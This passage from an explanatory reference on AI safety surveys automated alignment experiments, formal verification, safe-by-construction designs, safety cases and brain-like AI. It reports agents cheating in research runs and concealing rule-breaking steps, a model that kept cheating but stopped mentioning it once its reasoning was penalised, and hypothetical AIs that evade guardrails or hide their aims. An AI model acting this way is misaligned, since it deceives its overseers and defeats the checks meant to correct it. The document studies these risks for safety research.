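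In a separate trial, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored close to the released model on the same ten failures, so the approach isn't limited to small models.

When the agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not generalise. Similarly, in the coin experiments, agents that saw coins in more places were more likely to learn to seek them. In both cases, the same general training method gave better or worse results depending on how much unintended behaviour the data and scoring ruled out. This is evidence against the view that gradient descent produces unwanted goals whatever people train on.

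Chen and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about a capable system that hides its aims. They reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them, and they deliberately chose failures that public tests can measure. A system hiding its aims would try to pass such tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much AI safety work is hard to check, and that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a system that wasn't safe.

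Some of the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment also cheated. Monitoring detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and others concealed a step that broke the rules, such as using data from the tests. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs from their results, but undetected cheating may remain.

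## Designs meant to be safe by construction

Chen and colleagues measured faults in trained models and then tried to train the faults away. Connor Leahy, a founder of Conjecture, thinks that safety needs the opposite order. Replying to Byrnes's question about tyres and source code, he gave a rule of thumb that in any field, people who want something both complex and secure restrict how they build it, rather than building it any way they like and securing it afterwards. A program written in simple, well-understood patterns can be quite easy to prove safe, but it can be almost impossible to prove anything about a program of unknown origin. Leahy thinks a network of 175 billion trained numbers is in much the same position as the program of unknown origin.

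Grosse (2019), in *Security at Extreme Scales*, similarly argues that sceptics should be able to verify that the systems controlling nuclear weapons are secure, instead of generalising from the fact that nothing seems to have gone wrong so far. Grosse thinks this will take better formal methods (techniques for proving that a system meets a written specification). Large language models have been getting bigger, whereas Grosse thinks verification will also take systems that are many orders of magnitude smaller, with less code and fewer authors.

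### What no checker can decide

A firm might hope to avoid these restrictions by using a perfect checker, a program that could read any other program and report whether it was safe. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can do this even for the simple question of whether a program ever finishes. Suppose a checker could answer that question for every program. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would run forever if the checker predicted that it would finish, and stop if the checker predicted that it would run forever, so the checker would be wrong either way.

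Rice's theorem extends this result to every question about what programs do, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. For example, no checker can determine for every program whether it ever leaks a courier firm's customer list. For any program P, we can write another that runs P in isolation and leaks the list only if P finishes. We could then use a perfect leak checker to determine whether P finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible for programs in general.

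Neither theorem rules out proofs about particular programs. For example, it is possible to prove that a program will finish if it handles each of 200 parcels once and then stops. A cautious checker can approve a program only when it finds a proof that the program is safe, and reject all others, including many safe ones. Developers then have to write programs that the checker can approve, which is the kind of restriction Leahy has in mind.

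He warned that it can be hard to prove things about even very simple programs, and gave the Collatz conjecture as an example. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved this for every starting number. Another participant pointed out that computers have confirmed it for every number up to 2^71, so restricting a program to 64-bit starting numbers guarantees that it reaches 1.

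People may be unable to prove what a program will do even when they can read its rules in a minute. *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* (Brubaker) describes one such program, called Antihydra, which has only six internal states. The goal of the busy beaver game is to find the largest number of steps that a program with a given number of states can run before it stops. For five states the answer is 47,176,870. For six, the answer depends on whether Antihydra ever stops. In effect, Antihydra starts with 8 and keeps adding half of the current number, rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It stops if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. That looks extremely unlikely, but nobody can prove that it won't happen.

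### Proofs about learned models

A single pass through a neural network is a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always finishes. A computer could in principle check every case, but there are too many to check in practice. In the networks described at the start of this reference, each unit either passes its number on or replaces it with zero, so 300 units have up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. They also built a checker that splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary, and used it on networks designed for advising aircraft on how to avoid collisions, which had 300 units each, far fewer than the millions in large language models.

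A single decision tree is much easier to check. A tree with 1,000 endpoints divides the possible inputs into 1,000 groups, and a checker can examine each group in turn. But people usually get good accuracy by having many trees vote, and 100 trees with ten endpoints each can have up to 10^100 combinations of endpoints. Alex Kantchelian and colleagues showed in 2016 that finding the smallest change to an input that fools such a collection is also a problem for which nobody knows a method that is fast in the worst case. Replacing a network with a collection of trees therefore doesn't remove the difficulty.

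Logistic regression is simple enough to verify by hand, but verification can show that a model is fragile, as it does for the earlier model that told 3s from 8s. Changing every pixel by 0.05 could move that model's total by at most 3.92. Any image with a total above 3.92 is therefore provably safe from that attack, but the image with a total of 3 is not.

Katz and colleagues could also state exactly what they wanted to prove, because it concerned the distances, angles and speeds of two aircraft. But nobody knows how to write "does not deceive its user" as a condition on a language model's numbers.

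Four proposals try to get round these difficulties by changing the design. All of them still use neural networks somewhere.

| Proposal | What people would check or control | What remains a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly coded AI | Source code | The language model that writes the code, and some small recognisers |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | A proof about the system's effects | Often the AI that the proof covers |
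| Scientist AI | The training objective, and probabilities of harm | Most of the system |
| Objective-driven AI | The costs that its plans must keep low | Perception, the world model and usually more |

### AI written as plain code

Segerie and Gédéon's *Constructability* (2024) proposes using language models to write a capable AI as ordinary code. Every new feature or correction would be a pull request, a proposed change that reviewers can examine before accepting it. Language models would review the code, automatic tests would check each part separately, and people would watch the system in simulations before releasing it. The system could not continue learning after release.

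Programs built from readable rules are meant to remove the danger of goals that nobody wrote. If a game-playing program had learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, a reviewer could find that rule and change it. If a program that scores job applications had begun to mark down women, an engineer could delete the responsible rule from the code without retraining anything.

Segerie and Gédéon's best evidence that plain code can achieve a lot is the chess program Stockfish, which used no deep learning before 2020. Between its first and tenth versions, its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from 2,748 to 3,528, while the code stayed at about 14,000 lines. By the standard Elo formula, the later version should score about 99% of the points in a match against the earlier one. They also cite Eureka, which uses a language model to write short reward functions for robots, and these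 outperform functions written by human experts.

Segerie and Gédéon try to estimate how much code a general system would need. Someone who learned one concept every minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million, and at ten lines of code each, that makes 100 million lines, about the size of Apple's macOS. So the amount of code needn't be absurdly large, but Cyc had 30 million rules and never became generally intelligent. The estimate also assumes that a concept fits in ten lines, which the argument about tyres puts in doubt. Segerie and Gédéon themselves treat it as an open question whether plain code, or a hybrid with small networks, could beat AlphaZero at Go or match GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

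Researchers tested a small hybrid system on photographs, mostly of daisies. Separate networks of 960 weights learned to recognise petals, the yellow disk, leaves and stems, and networks of 25 weights combined the results. The system was right 76% of the time on a test where guessing would give 50%, while an ordinary network with about 1,000 weights reached 92%. The parts were interchangeable, since a petal recogniser from a different training run could replace the original with no noticeable loss. But a large neural network had cut the photographs into pieces, and the researchers had to sort the pieces by hand because language models were too unreliable at it.

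Under this plan, the language model that writes the code remains a source of danger. Segerie and Gédéon want it confined to a laboratory under close supervision, with an international agreement that nobody releases such models directly. They call this coordination "very unstable". They work on the assumption that they can neglect deep deception, in which a system hides its aims from every check. If that assumption is wrong, the model could hide a flaw in 100 million lines of readable code, which nobody will ever read in full. Even if the code is clear, someone could also steal it and do harm with it.

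Language models have become much better programmers since 2024, which helps with writing the code. But this improvement is not evidence that the finished code can do what a large network does, and nobody has shown a plainly coded system with anything like a language model's range of abilities.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposed a stricter standard with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

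The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof can cover what it produces instead of how it works. Checking a proof doesn't take great ingenuity, even though finding one may. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but if a stranger suggests 89 and 97, anyone can multiply them to check, without trusting the stranger. Likewise, an untrusted AI could submit a plan with a proof that the plan is safe, and a small, simple program could check the proof. A hostile AI would gain nothing by lying unless it found a fault in the checker, the specification or the world model.

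The world model is where a proof can most easily go wrong. Suppose a courier firm's delivery robot travels at 4 metres per second. It notices people 5 metres away, takes half a second to react, and then brakes, losing 4 metres per second of speed every second. The distance it needs to stop is

4 × 0.5 + 4² ÷ (2 × 4) = 2 + 2 = 4 metres

The firm proves that its robot will always stop at least a metre short of anyone standing in its path. In autumn, wet leaves halve the braking force, so the stopping distance becomes 2 + 4 = 6 metres and the robot hits a pedestrian. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to a pavement without leaves.

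The firm could improve the proof by assuming only the weaker braking and lowering the top speed to 3 metres per second. The stopping distance would then be 1.5 + 2.25 = 3.75 metres, even on leaves. The proof would still fail on ice, and deliveries would take longer. The specification may also be wrong. If it requires only that the robot not hit anyone, the robot could meet it and still stop suddenly on a busy cycle path, causing two cyclists to crash into each other as they try to avoid it.

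Readers of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* raised both problems in the discussion under it. One was not convinced that guarantees about a model are useful when nobody knows what happens if reality differs from the model. Another called the idea of penalising an AI for making anything certain that its specification doesn't require "a two-edged sword", because no specification captures everything people care about, and they want many of the unmentioned things to stay likely. He also asked whether limiting the specification to a fixed period would mean having no guarantee about what happens afterwards.

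A capable planner makes errors in the world model more serious, for the reason Garrabrant gave about checkers. Suppose the model is wrong about one plan in 10,000. A plan chosen at random would rarely be affected, but a planner that compares a million plans will come across about 100 that the model gets wrong. If the model rates some of those above every plan it judges correctly, the planner will pick one of them. Defenders of the framework can reply that a world model can include uncertainty and only needs to be cautious, not exact. This works well for pavements, where engineers know roughly how bad the braking can get. A cautious assumption is harder to identify for a plan that involves persuading people.

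The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, funded a programme on the framework and put Dalrymple in charge. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised statement of the programme's thesis, recalls that it originally set out to show that frontier AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical domains. In November 2025, the programme moved away from its plan to invest in specialised AI systems that could use its mathematical tools. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), frontier AI had improved so quickly that broadening the tools themselves now seemed more useful. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the part of the programme that was to develop a general-purpose workflow as cancelled.

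The programme now concentrates on the mathematical tools and on showing their value in cybersecurity. Nora Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple, who had led it for almost three years (ARIA 2026). Cybersecurity suits formal methods because a computer's behaviour is far easier to describe exactly than a city's or a patient's. The new focus may therefore produce useful proofs sooner, though they will apply less directly to AI that acts in the wider world.

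### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues propose an AI without goals in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories that could explain its data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track the uncertainty in their outputs. The design builds on probabilistic deep learning, so Bengio and colleagues blame the way companies train neural networks to act, imitate people and please them, rather than the networks themselves.

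They want to use the system as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if it was too high. Suppose two theories fit the evidence about an action. One has a probability of 0.9 and implies a 0.1% chance of harm. The other has a probability of 0.1 and implies a 50% chance. The overall chance is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

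A guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and allow it.

Bengio and colleagues expect the design to become safer with more computing power. Its training objective has a single best solution, the right probabilities given the data and the starting assumptions, and more computing power brings the system closer to it. They cite evidence that present systems, by contrast, become more prone to deception with more training. A single best solution would also answer the objection that many goals fit the same training data. But no real network reaches the best solution. A network that is nearly perfect on average could still be badly wrong on a few unusual questions, and an agent trying to get past the guardrail would search for those questions.

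Predictions can influence events even if the predictor has no goals. A forecast that one candidate will win an election may help that candidate. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. They also keep its training objective independent of its interactions with the real world, so that training can't reward it for bringing about what it predicted.

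A Scientist AI would not plan, so one step in the argument from goals would not apply to it. The design would do little to prevent human misuse, because a doomsday cult could also use an accurate account of how a virus spreads. Someone could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would most probably achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Bengio and colleagues know that some people will build agents anyway, which is one reason they want the guardrail. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the design. The design is still at the research stage, and nobody has yet built a Scientist AI that could supervise the most capable agents.

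### Objective-driven AI

LeCun first described his own alternative in 2022. In his design, a learned world model, such as JEPA, predicts the results of a plan. A separate component adds up the plan's costs for failing at the task and for breaking rules that engineers fixed in advance. The system adjusts the plan to make the total cost as low as it can, and only then acts. For example, if a robot's quickest route costs 5 for time and 100 for passing too close to a child, the robot instead takes a longer route that costs only 20, all of it for time.

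LeCun argues that such a system is safe because it can only look for plans that score well on its objective, so a clever prompt can't make it break the rules. People can find, read and change the objective, which partly addresses the worry about goals that nobody chose. Some of the worry remains, because the penalty for approaching a child depends on the network's learned concept of a child. MIRI's diamond-maker had the same problem with its concept of carbon.

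This design also fits the argument from instrumental convergence better than a chatbot does, because it plans toward an explicit objective. Engineers can give it a new task by changing that objective, which is close to what Turner and Tadepalli mean by retargetable. A rule against resisting shutdown could help, but only if the penalty for breaking it was high enough and the world model detected every form of resistance. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and now pursues this research at his own company, AMI Labs.

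### Trusting a system that outthinks its builder

A builder can't check a superintelligent system by reviewing each thing it will do. Whoever builds a more capable agent usually has to approve its design without knowing exactly how it will act, which Yudkowsky calls Vinge's principle, after Vernor Vinge. For example, Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves against Kasparov, because anyone who could would have been able to play as well as Deep Blue. But they could expect it to play good chess, because they knew what its search was designed to find.

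MIRI's early plan was to prove that a hand-written AI would keep its goals each time it improved itself. The proof would still cover the AI's goals even if its final version were impossible to understand.

The plan ran into a difficulty in logic that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. They called it the tiling problem, because they wanted each agent to approve a successor like itself, as identical tiles cover a floor. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, in some system of mathematics T, that the action is safe. It wants to switch on a cleverer successor that follows the same rule. Since it can't foresee the successor's actions, it has to argue in general terms:

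1. The successor will act only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can't prove step 2. By Löb's theorem, if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" for some statement P, then T can prove P. If T could prove this conditional for every statement, including 0 = 1, it could prove that 0 = 1 and would be useless for judging what is safe.

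The agent can get round this by giving its successor a weaker system whose proofs T can show to be reliable. Each successor must then give the next one a weaker system still. With ten such systems, each able to show only that the weaker ones are reliable, the agent can rebuild itself only nine times. Later work relaxed the demand for certainty. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and comes to trust its own later judgements. It needs far too much computing power to be practical.

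Neural networks avoid this obstacle only because nobody requires them to prove anything before they act. When a language model helps to train its successor, neither the model nor its developers have proof that the successor will share the model's goals. Avoiding the obstacle therefore doesn't give trained systems any guarantee that proof-based designs lack.

Even if Löb's theorem posed no obstacle, designers would still have to specify what the successor should preserve. One candidate is corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct it. An obvious way to get this is to make the AI unsure of its goals, so that it asks its creators. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution* objects that this only moves the problem to how the AI learns from their answers. A sufficiently powerful AI might take its creators' brains apart to find out how they would respond to every possible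 question. The essay argues that a formal solution would be desirable but that there is no sign of one coming, because gradient methods have been so successful without it.

### Safety cases for trained systems

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for trained systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for railways and nuclear plants. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, whereas a safety case can combine proofs, tests, expert judgement and plans for what to do if something fails.

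Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent trials of its agents in a sealed test environment, and none escapes. The developer can then be about 95% confident that the true escape rate is below 0.3%, which would still allow up to 3,000 escapes in a million runs. The estimate holds only if later runs resemble the trials, and they might not if an agent behaves well because it knows it is being tested. A proof that the environment's software has no way out would cover every agent, however clever, but only to the extent that the proof's model of the computer was accurate.

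Because trials take place in the real world, they can reveal problems that proofs miss. A few runs on an October pavement would have revealed the trouble with leaves, which no amount of checking the robot's proof could have done. Trials and proofs therefore work best together. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, a safety case for OpenAI's test would have had to justify the assumption that agents couldn't communicate with one another. That assumption was false, so the safety case would have helped only if someone had examined it closely enough to find the error.

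### Feasibility and cost

Formal verification takes a lot of work. The standard example of success is seL4, the core of an operating system, with roughly 10,000 lines of code. Proving that the code met its specification took about 20 person-years. At that rate, 100 million lines would take 200,000 person-years, and the real figure could be higher because large systems have more interactions between their parts. Segerie and Gédéon think writing readable code takes orders of magnitude less work than proof. Their example is SQLite, a database that became one of the most widely used and secure programs in the world without a proof. Its developers wrote 590 lines of tests for every line of code.

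AI could reduce the human work required. Segerie and Gédéon cite a forecast that copies of a language model in 2030 could do 1.8 million years of human work, nine times the figure for 100 million lines. One participant in the discussion with Byrnes thought that the old plan for provably friendly AI could never have worked without an AI strong enough to help with the proofs, and that such an AI now exists or nearly does. This argument is persuasive for proofs, which a simple program can check, but less so for specifications, because no program can check whether a specification captures what people want.

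The more common objection is that nobody will wait for such designs. In an exchange in *All of Connor Leahy's Comments + Replies*, Leahy says the decision to use systems that people can't read is political. A critic replies that this is a bad place to rely on governments, because the incentive to choose capability is huge and the boundary between readable and unreadable is fuzzy, and asks whether Leahy is making a "large-ish gamble" that readable systems can compete with unreadable ones. Elsewhere in the discussion, Leahy argues that any technical plan needs some mechanism for stopping reckless developers, though he doesn't claim it will be easy to get.

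A participant in the discussion with Byrnes argued that systems of explicit rules fell behind in the 1990s and would not catch up even with decades of work. Another accepted that these systems work less well, but wrote that people should agree to use them anyway if the method that works better would probably kill everyone and they probably wouldn't.

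## How the danger would shift if language models gave way to another method

Many people who doubt that language models can become generally intelligent conclude that catastrophe is remote. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that superintelligence would be extremely risky if it arrived before researchers had learned to align it, but considers that prospect remote and concludes that there is "still plenty of time". This assumes that if language models fall short, a method that succeeds will take a long time to arrive. Even a long wait would be of little use if people spent it making language models safe and the new method brought different dangers.

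### Doubts about scaling

Many researchers share the doubt about language models. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 of them for a report published in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). Brookings reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, more than 60% expected human-like reasoning to need symbolic methods. Gary Marcus also thinks symbolic methods are needed, while LeCun thinks the mistake is to learn from language instead of from the world it describes.

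The forum post *For the Record* (early 2023) went further and predicted that the first superintelligence would contain no deep learning. One commenter gave that less than a 15% chance. The post still said that such a machine might kill everyone, so a person can doubt that deep learning will produce superintelligence and still think superintelligence is dangerous.

Some of the evidence for these doubts is now out of date. In July 2025 Brookings saw no sign that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as a technician. A year later, agents tested by Chen and colleagues found training methods that beat human researchers' ideas. In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, its AI could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. The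 ARC Prize Foundation reported that the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. In July, though, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

These results don't prove the 76% wrong. Much of the recent progress in today's systems came from reinforcement learning, which a respondent who meant only that predicting more text wouldn't be enough could count as the missing ingredient. But the results make it riskier to plan on a long delay. When a reader pointed out that AI might stall, as it has before, Steven Byrnes agreed that nothing guarantees further progress, but called that "the wrong threshold". People prepare for dangers that aren't certain, as they do when they buy fire insurance.

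### How long a new method might take

In a May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts, for the sake of argument, the doubters' premise that highly capable AI needs another advance as big as the transformer, which was then nine years old. He estimates how long that advance will take using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again.

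His figures follow if today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between the last advance and the next. Suppose the last advance came *a* years ago. If the next comes within *t* years, the whole gap is at most *a* + *t* years long, so at least *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*) of it has already passed. The fraction that has passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, which gives

chance of an advance within *t* years = 1 − a ÷ (a + t) = t ÷ (a + t)

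With *a* = 9 and *t* = 3, the chance is 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. Alexander uses the same rule to estimate the wait for an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, and rounds the result to five years. He notes that this is about as long as the wait forecast by people who expect language models to be enough. The table's other two rows show the rule applied to older and newer advances on his list.

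| Size of advance needed | Years since the last one | Years until the chance is 25% | Years until the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 | 16 |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 19.7 | 59 |

The answer depends heavily on which past advance we choose for comparison. The rule also uses no information except elapsed time. In 1976, nine years after the first multi-layer networks, it would have given the same 25% chance of a comparable advance within three years, but the next one on Alexander's list came 34 years later. The rule allowed a 21% chance of waiting at least that long, so the delay doesn't refute it, but it does show how wide the range of possible waits is. If highly capable AI needs two more advances, the 25% is the chance of only the first.

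Alexander expects the wait to be shorter than the rule predicts. Later discoveries may be harder, but the number of AI researchers has grown very fast, and AI itself may soon contribute. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer mostly because companies had to build up to the necessary scale, and they now have the computers. He also argues that companies won't risk a new method while language models keep improving, but will try the available proposals within months if progress stops. This fits poorly with his calculation, because a new method's arrival would then depend on when language models stop improving rather than on how many years have passed.

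In the discussion of Byrnes's work, one critic argued that language models are the only reason anyone expects highly capable AI soon. If they fail, he saw no reason to expect a much better method within ten years, since neuroscientists have long searched for the brain's algorithm without finding it. Another participant replied that experiments on the scale of a brain have only recently become affordable. He put the computation in a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. He thought such reasons alone justify at most about a 25% chance of a much better method within ten years. That is much lower than Alexander's estimate, but too high to dismiss the danger as remote.

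### A learner modelled on the brain

Byrnes thinks the next method will be more dangerous than language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* and *Foom & Doom 2*, both from 2025, he predicts that someone will discover how the human brain learns and build AI that learns the same way. This AI would use reinforcement learning, build a model of the world and plan with it. He compares the design to MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games by building its own model of how they work. MuZero uses deep neural networks, so brain-like AI could replace language models without replacing deep learning.

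His case has five premises:

1. Language models can't go far beyond what people already know.
2. Another learning algorithm can, because human brains run one.
3. Once an AI with that algorithm does anything impressive, superintelligence will follow quickly and cheaply.
4. This AI would get its abilities by pursuing reward instead of imitating people, so it wouldn't pick up human kindness along the way.
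5. Nobody knows how to write a reward that would make it care about people.

In the comments under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes defends the claim about language models by imagining millions of them sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans invented writing, science and industry without an outside teacher. Byrnes thinks today's models couldn't do the same, because they have no reliable way to decide which new ideas to keep, so their errors would build up. A program could repeatedly retrain them on their own discoveries, but then, according to *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, the learning would come from the retraining program and not from imitation.

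A commenter asked why a good enough imitation of people wouldn't include the way they invent things. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not how Joe changes in between, at least if the subject is missing from the model's training data. This may be true of pure imitation, but it is less clear for current systems, which also learn by trial and error from automatically checked answers.

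Byrnes's evidence for a better algorithm is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of about 100 million repeating units of similar design. People whose brains evolved for life on the African savannah later invented computers, and the brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome. This is good evidence that a powerful learning algorithm exists, but weaker evidence that it is very different from present networks. Some of Byrnes's critics think transformers already do much of what the cortex does.

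The premise about speed has the least support. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive brain-like AI to superintelligence would take zero to 30 person-years of research, over at most two years. He also expects that one gaming graphics card could train an AI as capable as a person. Critics answer that a weaker and more expensive version would come first. They argue that evolution built the brain in small steps that were each useful, so engineers who had found only some of those steps should already have something worth using. Engineers could also combine it with a language model, which would make progress more gradual.

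Byrnes replies that a half-finished brain-like AI would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would notice it until it was nearly complete. He also thinks that adding imitation would hinder it, because a person forced to repeat a puzzling remark would learn less than one who asked what it meant. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a great deal of money, but gives exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. The critics' case seems stronger, since he gives no measurements for his figures. But brain-like AI could be ruthless even if it took 20 years to improve.

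To explain why a brain-like AI would be ruthless, Byrnes gives the example of a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. An AI that watches him learns that people who queue get ice cream, but it doesn't start wanting to queue, or caring whether Ahmed gets any, unless its reward gives it a reason. By contrast, pretraining a language model on polite sentences makes it more likely to write them.

Byrnes thinks that people also learn by reinforcement. He argues that most of them aren't ruthless because evolution gave them social instincts that make kindness rewarding in itself, and that programmers would have to give an AI something similar. Obvious attempts fail under strong optimisation. An AI rewarded whenever a person is happy might drug that person. One that loses reward when people notice it lying might learn to avoid getting caught. If programmers trained a network to recognise good behaviour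 and used its output as the reward, Byrnes expects that a capable planner would find bad behaviour that the network misclassifies as good, much as the attackers' altered images fooled the digit classifiers.

Byrnes doesn't think the problem is hopeless, because programmers could write an AI's reward themselves, whereas evolution had to shape human drives indirectly. He guesses that the part of the brain's reward system that produces compassion would amount to dozens or hundreds of lines of readable code, which makes him more hopeful than Yudkowsky. Nobody has written that code yet, but Byrnes is trying to work out what it would be.

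Brain-like AI is only one possible successor to language models. LeCun's planner would also pursue an explicit objective, while Scientist AI would pursue no goals. Byrnes argues that any AI able to go far beyond human knowledge, whether a new kind or a heavily modified language model, has to search for actions that achieve results. If he is right, language models are fairly safe because their abilities come from imitation, and they would lose that safety as they became more capable.

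### Protection from imitating people

Some researchers' optimism depends on AI being built from language models. *How hard a problem is alignment?* describes becoming less worried over the past five years, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. Anyone who reasons this way should become more worried if a different kind of AI replaced language models.

Byrnes uses invented figures to illustrate how much of a language model's ability comes from imitation. In his example, an untrained network has a 1 in 10^50 chance of writing a correct answer to a hard mathematical problem. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, training on human ratings to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checked answers to 30%. Pretraining therefore multiplies the chance by 10^47, and later training multiplies it by only 300. On this picture, later training mostly selects among habits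 the model got from human text. But a factor of 300 is enough to turn a model that almost never succeeds into a useful one, and it could also make a rare harmful habit common.

To see how selection affects kindness, suppose a pretrained model has 100 habits of dealing with people. Forty are kind and stay kind, five are kind only until betrayal is advantageous, and 55 are rude or incoherent. Human raters can remove the 55 but can't tell the other habits apart, so the 40 steadily kind habits still outnumber the five by eight to one. Reinforcement learning on difficult tasks rewards whatever succeeds, which may favour the five. Byrnes illustrates the same process with a series of pie charts that aren't based on measurements.

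The evidence since 2025 is mixed. Byrnes cites complaints from heavy users that models trained this way lie and cheat more than earlier ones. The misalignment that Anthropic traced to reward hacking is stronger evidence, because it spread to other tasks. But the host of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* noticed that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become surprisingly capable while remaining friendly and willing to accept correction. Better scoring may let companies make models more capable with little loss of kindness. Byrnes doubts that the loss can ever be zero, because an AI can do almost any task better if it secretly gathers resources.

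A brain-like AI trained without imitation would never have the forty kind habits to begin with.

### Reasoning that people can read

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. METR learned from this written reasoning that OpenAI's agents were worried about a check that didn't exist. The models reason in human language because they learned from human text. Their writing also becomes part of their input, so it can carry intermediate results from one step to the next.

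Reinforcement learning can weaken this protection because it usually rewards the answer, not the clarity of the reasoning. Rewarding innocent-looking reasoning can weaken the protection further. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that readable reasoning had declined in GPT-6 Astra.

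Designers could also let a model reason without words by feeding its internal numbers straight back in as input. They might want to do this because the model could pass along details that a single word leaves out. In Llama 3.1 405B, a choice among 128,256 tokens carries at most about 17 bits of information. The 16,384 numbers that represent a word inside the model take up 262,144 bits if each uses 16, about 15,000 times as many, though a model probably couldn't use all that capacity. To follow this kind of reasoning, people would have to rely on imperfect tools such as Anthropic's lens.

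A system that had never learned a human language would be even harder to interpret. The lens translates internal patterns into words, which such a system would not have, so researchers would need another way to work out what its parts represent.

### Training runs that regulators can see

The most capable language models need huge training runs, which few companies can afford and which are hard to hide. Some laws rely on this. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

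A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. By this estimate, pretraining Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold. A developer can calculate this before training starts, well before anyone can test the model. The estimate is a useful warning only as long as dangerous ability requires a lot of training compute.

That link is already weakening. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose results it described as comparable to those of OpenAI's o1. R1's base model used 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took an estimated 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users, but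 it first has to know that the model deserves attention.

Brain-like AI would weaken the link much further if Byrnes is right about the computing power it would need. If a gaming graphics card performs 10^14 operations a second, a hundred of them running for two weeks would perform about 1.2 × 10^22, less than 1/800 of the European threshold. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The two-week training run would fall below that line too, and a system that learned to plan and act without producing any of these outputs would fall outside the description however much computing power it used.

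Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people and organisations could train such a system once the method was known. If so, governments would gain little by monitoring every giant data centre. If his critics are right that an expensive version would come first, the threshold might cover that version, and governments would have some time to write new rules before cheaper versions spread. Later imitators could still escape the regulation that applied to the original developer.

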